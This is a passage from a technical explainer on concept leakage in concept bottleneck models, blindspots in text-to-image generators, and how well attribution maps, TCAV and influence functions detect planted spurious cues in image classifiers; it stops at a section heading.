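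Leakage also distorts weights. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the network had labels for only two. Its values for those two concepts predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for their true values, because the network's values had absorbed information about the third concept. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) Adding an unnamed unit to hold that information did not solve the problem. The unit did not reliably capture the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones. In these experiments, one of the concepts appeared more important in the learned model than it really was.

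A protein model with an unknown part has the same two weaknesses. A large weight on one concept may partly reflect information about another concept. Information about aromaticity can also reach the output through the unknown part or through other concepts, even if aromaticity's weight is near zero. To test the unknown part, researchers could train a probe for aromaticity on it, ablate what the probe reads, and check whether the model predicts F, Y and W less accurately.

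### Training the decoder on true values

One remedy is to train the two halves of a bottleneck model separately. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the three training options that Koh and colleagues introduced. In joint training, both halves learn together. In sequential training, the concept detector learns first, and the second half then learns from its outputs. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels rather than the detector's outputs, so it cannot learn to exploit extra information hidden in those outputs. Sequential training does not have this safeguard, and it was the method used for the network that classified digits as odd or even.

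Independent training can reduce accuracy. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, the independently trained model misidentified 24.0% of the birds, about four percentage points more than the jointly trained model, although the difference on knee X-rays was slight. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy to the lack of information passing between the two halves of the model during training. Accuracy drops much more when the list of concepts is incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%.

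Independent training can keep the decoder from exploiting leaks in the named values, but it cannot keep aromaticity out of the unknown part of a protein model. The unknown part has no labels, so it has to be trained together with the rest of the model.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful as long as the model still responds properly when someone sets a concept. Bird classifiers with many unnamed units often stopped responding to these interventions under ordinary training. He added a loss that penalises wrong answers the model gives when all the named concepts are set to their true values. With this loss, the model with 500 unnamed units responded well.

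He also compared its weights with those of an independently trained model. For each bird species, he listed the five largest weights in both models, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45. Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.01. A model with an unknown part can therefore have weights that resemble those of a leak-free model, depending on how it was trained. The comparison covers only the largest weights of a classifier, so it provides little evidence about whether near-zero weights are equally trustworthy.

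Researchers can also test for leakage directly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. Shuffling keeps each label as common as before but unrelated to its image, so if the model still beats chance, its concept layer must be passing on other information. The test would need changing for CB-pLM, which could still predict amino acids through its unknown part. Researchers could instead shuffle the labels of a few dozen concepts, one at a time, and record how often the outgoing weights fall to zero. That would also give the error rate that the aromaticity experiment lacks.

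### Looking for spurious correlations

The weights may also show that the model has tied a concept to the wrong amino acids. For example, if highly charged proteins in the training data happened to contain a lot of glycine, which is neutral, the model might give charge a positive weight for glycine. A designer who turned up charge would then get extra glycine, which adds no charge.

A broader check compares whole concepts. Each concept has 20 outgoing weights, one per amino acid. If two concepts have nearly the same pattern of weights, increasing either one changes the protein in nearly the same way. Correlation is a suitable measure of similarity because, like softmax, it is unaffected by adding a constant to all 20 weights. It also doesn't depend on the weights' overall size, so it is meaningful only for concepts whose weights are clearly different from zero. If two concepts have similar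 weights, the next step is to check whether they are also correlated in the training data.

| Weight patterns | Concepts in the training data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Correlated | A real link, or a spurious one that the model has learned |
| Similar | Uncorrelated | The model has mixed up the two concepts |
| Different | Correlated | The model has kept the two concepts apart |

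Charge at pH 6 and charge at pH 7 belong in the first row, which is the difficult one. Their similarity is correct because the same four amino acids account for most of both. By the formula for charge, replacing a glutamate with a lysine raises the charge by about 2 at either pH, while replacing a neutral amino acid with a glycine changes neither. The two concepts should differ mainly at histidine. If they did not differ there, the model would have learned that the two values are correlated but not why.

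Few concepts have such a formula. For the rest, researchers need proteins that have one of the two concepts without the other, just as they use images of waterbirds on land to test whether a model relies on the bird or the background. If the database has no such proteins, researchers can suspect a spurious correlation from the weights but cannot confirm it.

Closely related concepts also make individual weights less reliable. When two concepts almost always have equal values, training determines only the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 predict the same amino acids as 1 and 0, or as 3 and −2. With weights of 1 and 0, the second concept looks unlearned, although the model is using the first in its place. With 3 and −2, turning up only the second concept pushes the protein in the wrong direction. The charge weights in CB-pLM had the expected signs, so this reversal had not happened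 there.

Weights that researchers estimate from data can be much further off. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the largest regression coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of steering with the corresponding features. Depending on the setting, 21% to 50% of these coefficients had the wrong sign. CB-pLM's decoder weights avoid this error because the model uses them to compute the scores. They give the exact immediate effect of an intervention, even if the model learned them from a misleading correlation.

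Ismail and colleagues planted only the aromaticity fault, so they did not test whether the weights would reveal a planted spurious correlation. Others can now look for natural ones without retraining, by comparing the weight patterns with correlations in the data. Prescient Design's public software library, *LBSTER*, includes four trained versions of CB-pLM with all 718 concepts, along with a tutorial on interventions. Planting a spurious correlation would require retraining, but the smallest version has only 24 million parameters.

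## Concepts that text-to-image models leave out

Ismail and colleagues could find a faulty control by reading their protein model's weights. Most text-to-image models have no named concepts to look up, and many companies keep the weights secret. But anyone who can use such a model can compare its pictures with real ones. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to search for "conceptual blindspots". A concept is a suppressed blindspot if it appears much less in generated images than in real ones, and an exaggerated blindspot if it appears much more. An unlearned concept here is one that the model does not produce, whether or not it represents the concept internally.

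### From captions to concept activations

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection of over five billion images from the web. They gave the captions to four generators trained on all or part of LAION-5B: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. Each generator made one image per caption, so every real image had a generated counterpart.

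DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabelled images, then turned each image into 261 vectors, nearly all of which describe small patches. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each vector as a sum of at most five features from a dictionary of 32,000. A feature's strength is its concept activation, which the researchers call "energy". Neither network is part of the generator, so the method needs nothing from the generator except its images.

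Sparse autoencoders usually learn a different dictionary in each training run. To make the dictionary more stable, the researchers required each of its directions to be a weighted average of vectors from real images. These images came from ImageNet, so the dictionary reflects ImageNet's 1.28 million training images rather than the LAION images under study.

To label a feature, Bohacek and colleagues looked at the images that activated it most strongly. They also tried to automate this with GPT-4o. Given a picture of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap marking the wood, GPT-4o described the ring. It recognised the wood only after they masked the rest of the picture.

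### The measure δ(k)

For each concept k, the researchers average its activation over the generated images, subtract its average over the real ones, and pass the difference d through a sigmoid:

δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

If the averages are equal, d is 0 and δ is 0.5. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Suppose a concept's average activation is 3.0 in real images and 0.8 in generated ones. Then d is −2.2, e^2.2 is about 9, and δ is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, which is the lower cut-off. δ reaches the upper cut-off when d is +2.2.

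In their main analysis, the researchers also applied a temperature of 0.8 to the sigmoid. If they divided d by this temperature, as is usual, the lower cut-off corresponds to a difference of about −1.8. Changing the temperature changes how many concepts cross the cut-offs but not their ranking, so the ranking is more informative than the number of blindspots.

The formula also works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one real image out of 100, with an activation of 10, which is near the maximum. Its average activation is 0.1, so even if the generator never draws it, δ only falls to about 0.47. Bird feeders are probably rarer than that, yet the researchers found them suppressed, so they presumably rescaled the activations first. Their appendix mentions a normalisation step but doesn't give its formula.

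Averages can also hide errors. A generator that draws bird feeders as often as it should, but for the wrong captions, gets a δ of 0.5. The same could happen with six-fingered hands, one of the failures that motivated the study, if the "hand" feature responds to them as strongly as to normal hands.

### What four generators left out

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included wood textures and palm trees. Some blindspots were specific to one generator. Kandinsky, for example, left out pans, which the other three drew well. All four failed to produce solid white on documents, even when given a caption that mentioned it, and all four drew heavy, nearly black shadows under animals. The researchers found no clear case of a concept that only one generator exaggerated.

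| Generator | Skewness of δ | Correlation of δ with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.40 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −0.54 | 0.82 |
| PixArt | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Kandinsky | −0.23 | 0.46 |

The δ values for all four generators were negatively skewed, meaning that they stretched further toward omission than toward exaggeration. The correlations show how far the generators share their blindspots. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one model's δ values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values explains. This is about two thirds for the two versions of Stable Diffusion, but only about a fifth between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and either of the other two generators. Since all four learned from LAION images, the collection as a whole cannot explain most of the blindspots. They may instead come from the particular subset each generator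 trained on, its design, or the settings used to run it.

The researchers also compared individual pairs of real and generated images. Some of the closest matches were poor evidence of learning, because the generator seemed to have copied a memorised template, such as the outline of a piece of clothing. Some of the worst matches had vague captions, while others had captions that clearly described something the generator failed to draw.

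Further training can narrow the gap. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned on people's preferences between images, the concept activations of its images were closer to those of the real images. The comparison covers all concepts together, so it does not show whether the extra training fixed any particular blindspot.

### Why rare concepts go missing

Bohacek and colleagues counted how many of the real images activated each concept, and found larger errors for rare concepts, especially suppressed ones. Rarity may not be the cause, because rare objects may also be small or intricate, and the sparse autoencoder may detect them less reliably because it was trained on few examples of them.

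Deliberately making a concept rare in the training data gives stronger evidence. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) trained small generators on 54,000 pictures of one coloured shape behind another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They then reduced the number of pictures with a given feature, such as a red shape at the back, while keeping the total constant. Accuracy declined slowly until the concept appeared in about 1% of the pictures, then dropped sharply. They saw a similar drop with photographs of faces.

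The 1% threshold is a poor guide for large generators. In this experiment, 1% is about 540 pictures, whereas 1% of LAION-5B is over 50 million. Many things that Stable Diffusion draws well must be rarer than that, so the number of examples probably matters more than their share of the dataset.

A model can also fail to learn a concept because the captions don't mention it. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues left a property out of every training caption but kept it in the pictures, prompts for that property worked little better than chance. This may help explain the white space on documents, since people who caption a document probably describe what is printed on it.

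Even when a generator has been trained on many examples of two things separately, it may fail to combine them. *RADIANCE* (2026) explains this with the example of a dolphin with thorns. The model has been trained on so many ordinary dolphins that it tends to leave out the thorns, even if it can draw thorns on their own. Measuring δ for "dolphin" and "thorns" separately could miss this failure, so Bohacek and colleagues also looked at which concepts appear together. Concepts appeared together about as often in the generated images as in the real ones, but many of the pairs were different. Some of these pairs could be spurious correlations, although the researchers did not test for this.

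### Other explanations for an absent concept

A low δ may be due to the caption. If a photograph of a bird feeder has the caption "our garden in spring", a generator that draws only flowers has still followed the caption. Many LAION captions are product descriptions or other web text that was never meant as an instruction. Newer generators' output also depends heavily on wording. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult image requests, the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Using a different rewriting model made almost no difference. The improvement shows that GPT-Image-2.5 could draw more than it did from the original prompts, though the rewritten prompts may have supplied facts it hadn't learned.

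Errors may also come from the sparse autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that every sparse autoencoder is built on assumptions about how a network represents concepts, and that these assumptions limit which concepts it can detect. If it misses a concept in both real and generated images, δ stays near 0.5 and any blindspot for that concept goes unnoticed. If it misses the concept only in generated images, perhaps because their textures look slightly different, the result is a false blindspot.

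A dictionary as large as 32,000 features can split one concept into several narrow features. If it had separate features for wooden and plastic bird feeders, a generator that drew only plastic ones would appear to have lost a concept, even though it still drew bird feeders with less variety. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with human labels and found that moderate dictionary sizes gave the most interpretable results.

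Bohacek and colleagues addressed both problems with a stress test of two concepts. They asked GPT-4o for 50 prompts about each concept, generated five images per prompt and inspected the results by eye. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, though it sometimes drew a string or a holder, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded. The results were reversed for glossy DVD discs. Vague captions cannot explain these failures, because the prompts named the object and the other generator could follow them. An encoder that fails to recognize the object cannot explain them either, because people checked the images. The test is convincing for these two concepts, but the researchers did not test the other blindspots this way.

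### When the generator can draw it after all

The way researchers sample images can also make a concept look unlearned. In the main comparison, each generator produced only one image per caption, at fixed settings. The guidance scale was 4.0 for Kandinsky and 7.5 for the others. A higher scale makes the image follow the caption more closely but usually reduces variety. All the images were 512 pixels wide, although the PixArt version was designed for 1,024. Some of the differences between generators may therefore come from the settings.

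Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, looked for attributes that a generator represents but rarely draws. Their method needs access to the model, because it trains a sparse autoencoder on the generator's own activations. It then scores each feature:

score = distinctiveness × (1 − share of images in which the feature is active)

Distinctiveness measures how much the images that activate a feature differ from the average image, which helps exclude features that are rare but meaningless. For the prompt "doctor", one feature the method found was for female doctors.

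On prompts about professions, the attributes found this way appeared in 20.5% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% from the larger SDXL. Naming them in the prompt made the mix of attributes much more even, lowering the researchers' measure of imbalance from 0.50 to 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.23 for SDXL. Comparing generated with real images could flag such attributes as suppressed, but a better prompt is enough to bring them out. The method only detects features that are active in at least some images, so it cannot find concepts that the generator never learned.

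Image generators sometimes fail to draw what a clear prompt describes, even when they are able to. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 could draw a child riding a swing but struggled with a carrot riding a swing. Without retraining the models, they moved the vectors for the prompt's words further apart, which made the rare parts of prompts more likely to appear. The result depended on the random noise from which generation starts. Across 500 starting points, the change brought the vectors closer to the prompt's meaning about 75% of the time. In the other cases, the rare part was often still missing, so the researchers added a second correction.

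Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues steered their generators with a vector optimised on example pictures of the target. After they removed every training picture with a square in front, prompts for such a picture failed completely, but steering succeeded more than half the time. The generators had seen squares at the back, so they could apply what they had learned to a new position. Steering was much less effective when the training captions left properties out, with average accuracy below 30% when captions included fewer than two of the four properties. Steering also requires pictures of the missing concept, which may be hard to find if the concept is rare.

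### Newer generators

Bohacek and colleagues tested four generators released in 2022 and 2023, and the abstract of *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* still named the same four when the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026. Recent benchmarks test different things, but they show that some newer models are far more capable. On abstract concepts in *ACVA-Bench* (2026), 90.4% of images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 passed, compared with 12.7% from the open model Qwen-Image. The hardest concepts were those that depend on what people are saying to each other, such as "excuse" and "criticism". GPT-Image-2 scored 0.83 out of 1 on this group, and Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 0.25.

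Text-to-image models still do poorly on requests that need specific knowledge. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on the kinds of requests people make on a commercial image platform, such as one for the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo. The best open models scored 21 to 28 out of 100, at most half the scores of the best commercial ones. In the researchers' database of 31,537 characters, objects and other visual subjects, 93.1% appeared in only one request, so no practical training set could include enough examples of them all.

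These benchmarks use automatic judges, which also make mistakes. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lens in the picture bends light correctly, and uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer them. On 480 images, Gemini's answers matched people's on 94.5% of the questions, but it caught only 80% of the errors that people had marked. False alarms partly offset the missed errors, so it reported about 13% fewer errors in total than people did.

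Benchmarks also depend on someone thinking of the right prompts, and few people would think to test white space on documents. Comparing real and generated images could reveal such gaps in commercial generators too. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a generator failed to learn a concept or was never trained on it.

If the generator never saw the concept, it needs outside information. Wang and colleagues gave generators access to web searches, but searching for every request made many images worse because the search results added irrelevant details to prompts the generator already handled well. Training a second model to search only for what the generator could not learn worked better.

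## Planted bugs that explanation methods were asked to find

Bohacek and colleagues could find blindspots by looking at the images a generator produced, but an image classifier outputs only a label. It can also score well on a test despite a fault, often because the test images contain the same spurious cues as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Many people therefore use explanation methods, which try to show what a trained model based its answer on. To find out whether these methods reveal real faults, researchers have tested them on models with deliberately planted faults.

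### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it contributed to the model's output, usually displayed as a heatmap. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blank image to the real one:

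attribution = (pixel's value − its value in the blank image) × average gradient along the path

In the invented waterbird classifier, which has a weight of 1 for feet and 3 for water, the gradients are 1 and 3 for every picture. For a duck on a lake, with both activations at 0.9 and a blank value of 0, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.9 to the feet and 2.7 to the water, which are exactly the terms the classifier adds together. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the methods can disagree.

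Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, hide parts of the image and fit a simple model to the changes in the output. Guided Backprop discards negative values at each layer when calculating the gradient, which makes the maps look cleaner.

### Four bugs and fifteen methods

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 attribution methods on bugs in the training data, the model's weights and the images the model receives after training.

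| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the maps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most maps emphasised the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Maps looked much the same with right and wrong labels |
| Damaged weights | Reset a trained network's layers to random values, starting at the top | Some methods' maps barely changed when the upper layers were reset |
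| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Some maps looked normal |

The researchers first checked that the planted bug had made the network rely on the background. On pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, the network gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal one that highlights only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the fifteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

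The researchers also report scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against a second ideal map. This map includes the tested method's own map of the background without the animal, so a high score partly shows that the method is consistent with itself. A method called VarGrad scored 0.98 against this map and 0.075 against the first.

In the tests with damaged weights, Guided Backprop and several related methods produced the same maps even when the network's upper layers were random. Those layers turn the network's features into an answer, so the maps cannot show which features the answer depends on. With unfamiliar images, the problem was how people read the maps. Two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits, produced gradient maps of the same clothing pictures with a visual similarity of 0.7, but their rankings of the pixels were essentially uncorrelated.

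Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With Gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people who saw the model that relied on backgrounds said that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map.

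### Tracing an answer to training images

Influence functions trace a model's answer back to its training data. They estimate how much the model's error on one test image would change if a given training image had counted for more in training. The influence is large if changing the model's weights to fit the training image better would also greatly change the error on the test image.

In a smaller test, Adebayo and colleagues took 50 images with a planted background and ranked the training images by their influence on each one. On average, 91% of the top 1% (86 images) also had a planted background. How far this exceeds chance depends on how common such images were in the training set. A random ranking would average about 50% if they made up half of the set, and about 90% if they made up nine tenths. The researchers call the result promising and say it needs much more testing.

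Influence functions also helped find wrong labels, where attribution maps had failed. A mislabelled image often strongly influences the model's error on that same image, because few other training images support its label. When the researchers ranked the training images by this self-influence, they had to check 11% of them on average to find a given mislabelled image, compared with 50% in random order.

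### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they had planted and where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know. Its example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

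They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added a cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they might tag every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

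Three measures then compared the attribution maps:

- The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps of spurious and normal models on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because nothing in the maps would alert the engineer.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps on images with the cue. A high score is bad here too, since the normal model ignores the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

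The known-signal measure was fairly high for the tag, but so was the variant of the false-alarm measure. The table gives the similarity to a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
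| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps resembled the ideal map almost as much when the model ignored the tag as when it relied on it, possibly because a tag has sharp edges, which stand out in many maps whatever the model uses. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it unless someone also checks a model known to be normal. The known-signal measure was much lower for the blurred background, at 0.13 to 0.21 on hand X-rays, so the maps failed even when the researchers knew the cue.

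Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault on images without the tag, but their numbers support this less clearly. They class the similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models on hand X-rays as weak for three of the four methods (0.35 to 0.39), so the maps did differ. But the maps of two normal models might differ just as much if the models started training from different random weights, and a difference is a warning sign only if it is larger than that.

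For *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each cue to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. On one dataset, it identified spurious models from Integrated Gradients maps at least 98% of the time, even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing obviously wrong with those maps. On the other dataset, accuracy for such images was only 59% to 69%.

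The maps therefore contain traces of the fault that people miss. But the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same cue, and an engineer who could train such models would already know what to look for. Cardozo and colleagues also found that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure in a simple test, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had measured almost no similarity between random images. The scores evidently depend on how researchers calculate them, so they mean little without a baseline.

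The models in the 2022 experiments relied on a cue either almost completely or hardly at all. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a finer test that plants a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100%. A good method should attribute less to the real concepts as the model relies more on the shortcut.

### Asking about a named concept

Some explanation methods test whether a model's answer depends on a particular concept, rather than highlighting pixels. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that represents the concept. Researchers find it by training a linear probe to separate images with the concept from images without it. The probe's weights form the vector v, and the concept activation of an image with activations z is v · z.

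The usual test, TCAV, measures how a class's score responds to a small step in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of the class's score with respect to z) · v

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity. If the concept is irrelevant to the class, the score should be around 50%.

When Adebayo and colleagues tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the TCAV scores revealed the spurious models. The scores did not reveal the blur, even when they tested for it. For concepts that a radiologist would choose, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference in scores between spurious and normal models, so someone who checked only those concepts would have had no warning of the tag. TCAV did give fewer false alarms than the attribution maps.

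Influence functions responded to all three cues, including the blur, but only if the test image contained the cue. The researchers also tried a common quality check that counts how many of the most influential training images share the test image's class. The spurious models scored better than the normal ones, so the check could make a faulty model seem more trustworthy.

In a second human study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues.

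| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. With a warning, only people using TCAV rejected the model. TCAV gave them a score for the suspicious concept, so they didn't have to notice the concept in a heatmap.

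### Horse detectors trained without horses

TCAV is only as reliable as its concept vectors, and a probe can learn the wrong cue just as a classifier can. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this for 148 concepts, such as "horse", in a standard image classifier:

1. Train a probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
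3. Train a second probe with those 50 false positives as its "horse" examples, against the original images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of them with horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Probes trained this way still identified the concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

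Some of this similarity comes from using the first probe to select examples for the second. The shared features may also belong to the animal rather than the background, since a cow that the first probe misclassifies as a horse has legs and a coat as well as a field around it. Still, the result shows that 81% accuracy is poor evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept.

In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of the background directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. The artificial images may also have disrupted the classifier itself, which could explain part of the drop. Heatmaps of the "building" vector often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there is a cue for an outdoor scene.

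Training the probes to match the object's outline made them less sensitive to the background, but not more useful. Their accuracy was 63% on ordinary images and 59% with random backgrounds. Averaging the activations over all positions in the image raised these figures to 73% and 61%.

If all the engineer's tagged example images came from one hospital, the "hospital tag" vector might therefore represent the brightness of that hospital's X-rays, and a high TCAV score could be due to brightness rather than the tag. Examples from several hospitals, or the same X-rays with and without a tag, would give a more reliable vector.

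### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, report more encouraging results with a method that doesn't require the user to name a cue. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, 196 in this case, and can process the image with some of them missing. This avoids a problem with hiding pixels behind a grey or black square, which can itself change the answer. The researchers removed one patch at a time and measured the loss of confidence in the correct class:

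influence of a patch = confidence with all patches − confidence without that patch

They then used the bounding box, a rectangle that people had drawn around the object in each image:

spuriosity score = largest influence outside the box / largest influence inside the box

If removing a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.2 and removing the object's most influential patch lowers it by 0.1, the score is 2. A score above 1 means the most influential patch in the image lies outside the box. A second version of the score uses averages instead of maximums.

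The researchers applied the method to almost 39,000 ImageNet images, after excluding those whose box covered nearly the whole picture. It found images in which the network relied on watermarks that nobody had planted. It also distinguished between three networks with the same design but different training. On images that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.35 for DINO, which was trained on unlabelled images, and 0.64 for a network trained on labelled ones. Another network trained without labels scored 0.68, so the lack of labels does not explain DINO's low score.

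The method assumes that everything relevant to the answer is inside the box and everything outside it is spurious. Kang and colleagues list several cases where this fails. In one picture of a rapeseed field, the box contains only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background. "Space bar", one of the highest-scoring classes, has a similar problem because the surrounding keyboard is good evidence for the class but lies outside the box.

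Small boxes also raise the score for a statistical reason. If the box covers one patch, the formula compares that patch's value with the largest value among the 195 others, and the largest of many numbers tends to be high even if they vary only by chance. This may partly explain why the average score for the network trained on labels was 0.88 for the smallest objects and 0.51 for the largest.

The method could miss other cues entirely. It counts a tag on the object as part of the object. If water fills half the picture, removing one patch leaves plenty of water, so each patch seems unimportant. Kang and colleagues did not test the scores against known spurious correlations, so it is unclear how many the method misses.

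### Confirming a cue and discovering one

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can confirm it with any of the three kinds of explanation, by using images that contain the tag and asking about the class that goes with it. The engineer also needs a normal model for comparison, especially with attribution maps. Adding the tag to other images and checking whether the answers change is a more direct test, which Adebayo and colleagues used to verify their planted bugs. Explanations are more useful for cues that are hard to add. For example, one model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which is hard to change in an existing X-ray.

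The explanation also has to come from the faulty model. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a second network learned to produce attribution maps for an image classifier. The researchers then retrained the classifier with a white circle in every picture of sunglasses. The first map still highlighted ordinary features, and it shifted to the circle only as the researchers adjusted it using the retrained classifier.

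Discovering an unknown cue depends partly on luck, because people usually inspect explanations one image at a time. If 2% of X-rays carry the tag, a random sample of 20 maps has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one from a tagged X-ray. The engineer must then notice the tag and realise that it matters. Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that divides images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work well for the stripes or the blur.

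Looking for patterns across a whole dataset relies less on luck. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes an earlier project that found spurious cues, without knowing them in advance, by grouping similar attribution maps. A cue that always appears in the same corner is easier to spot in a group of maps than in a single one. Kang and colleagues' spuriosity scores similarly help people choose which images to look at first. Other methods search a model's weights for candidate cues without labels.

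It may be possible to find a cue that is missing from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) first find the training images that most influenced an answer, then make an attribution map of those images. They measure influence by how similarly the test image and the training image would change the model's weights, and highlight the training pixels that most affect this similarity. They report that this exposed planted patches that ordinary attribution maps had missed. The engineer could then start with an X-ray that has no tag and find training images with the tag highlighted.

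## Bird classifiers that rely on the background

Someone who finds that a concept bottleneck model relies on an unwanted cue can delete the cue by setting that concept's outgoing weights to zero. Enouen and Galhotra tried this on classifiers that had learned to use backgrounds. It helped one model slightly and seriously damaged another, so they developed CBDebug, which also retrains the model on reweighted and altered images.

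### What six people chose to delete

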